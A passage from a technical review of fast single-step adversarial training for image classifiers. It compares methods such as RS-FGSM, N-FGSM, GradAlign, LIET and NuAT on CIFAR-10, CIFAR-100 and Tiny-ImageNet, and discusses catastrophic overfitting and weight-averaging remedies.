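Zhao and colleagues compared the sign patterns of different classes during RS-FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The classes formed separate groups at epoch 5, but the groups overlapped completely by epoch 20, after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign of a separate pathway, but gradients that had simply become erratic could produce the same overlap.

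An intervention gives better evidence. Zhao and colleagues added a term that favours perturbations unlike the running average for their class, which should make a shared trigger harder to learn. The effect on accuracy was large:

| Training and checkpoint | Unaltered | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, best | 54.69% | 26.01% | 17.85% | 12.63% |
| RS-FGSM, final | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
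| With the added term, final | 73.34% | 33.99% | 21.00% | 14.76% |

Training no longer collapsed, which supports the idea that patterns shared across a class contribute to the collapse. But accuracy under AutoAttack was less than half of what it was under ten-step PGD, so the gradient was probably still an unreliable guide for PGD.

The backdoor comparison also suggested ways to repair a network. Training a collapsed network on unaltered images restored it only temporarily, but penalizing weights far from their layer's average prevented the collapse. This fits the 2020 experiment with four filters, in which one edge filter kept growing until it dominated the gradient.

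### Twenty methods under the same conditions

Researchers had tested these methods with different networks and schedules, which makes the published figures hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Xin Yao trained each method for 100 epochs with the same network, softened labels and three seeds. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Seconds |
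|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| RS-FGSM | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| N-FGSM with Lin's penalty | 77.67% | 47.38% ± 0.18 | 1,864 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

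N-FGSM and GradAlign are equally robust within the variation between seeds, but GradAlign takes 2.9 times as long. N-FGSM is 2.7 percentage points behind PGD with averaged weights and takes 28% as long. LIET, a 2025 method by Pan and colleagues, removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the class scores of original and perturbed images. LIET and NuAT are both within half a percentage point of PGD with averaged weights.

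Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD. On CIFAR-10, they surpass PGD only when it is used without weight averaging. The benchmark averages weights for the single-step methods, so PGD with weight averaging is the fairer comparison.

Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark tests the network saved at its best epoch, judged by ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. When Pan repeated FGSM training under the same protocol, the training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, so the tested network presumably comes from an earlier epoch. Its low accuracy on unaltered images fits this explanation, as early stopping also lowered that accuracy in 2020.

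Weight averaging also delays the collapse. Among 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and never collapsed in the other seven. The scores therefore show each network's peak robustness, so a method that always collapses late can still rank well. The large standard deviation for RS-FGSM suggests that its runs did not all collapse at the same stage.

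The ranking also depends on the dataset. NuAT leads the fast methods in the table, but it scores 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. N-FGSM scores 24.86% and 18.79% on the same two datasets, compared with 26.90% and 19.77% for PGD with averaged weights. GradAlign scores 17.87% on Tiny-ImageNet, below N-FGSM.

Starting from stored perturbations instead of fresh noise did not reliably improve results. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGI, which reuses information from earlier in training, scored between 49.4% and 49.9%, as did three methods that start from a perturbation computed for many images. All four beat N-FGSM. But FGSM-MEP-CS, which starts from perturbations accumulated over earlier epochs, reached only 45.35%, and NuAT, which uses a random start, scored highest of all the fast methods in the benchmark. These methods also differ in other ways,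 such as penalties on changes in the network's predictions, so the benchmark cannot isolate the effect of the starting point.

In a study of weight drift, Pan introduced a training method that reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 under the same protocol in slightly more than an hour. Its attack begins with the 2017 random step, which moves every value up or down by exactly ε/2, then takes a full gradient step of ε and clips the result to the budget. Wong and colleagues had obtained poor, erratic results with this combination on MNIST. Pan added two penalties on the difference between the scores for original and perturbed images, but training still collapsed in two of four runs.

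Resetting the weights prevented this. If validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with their running average. Accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, while every observed collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. Three of the four final runs triggered no resets, and the fourth recovered after three resets.

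Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points was enough to delay one run's reset by an epoch. By then the average had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.94%. Pan also reports a collapsed run whose validation accuracy under PGD remained high, so a reset based on that figure would not have triggered. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.
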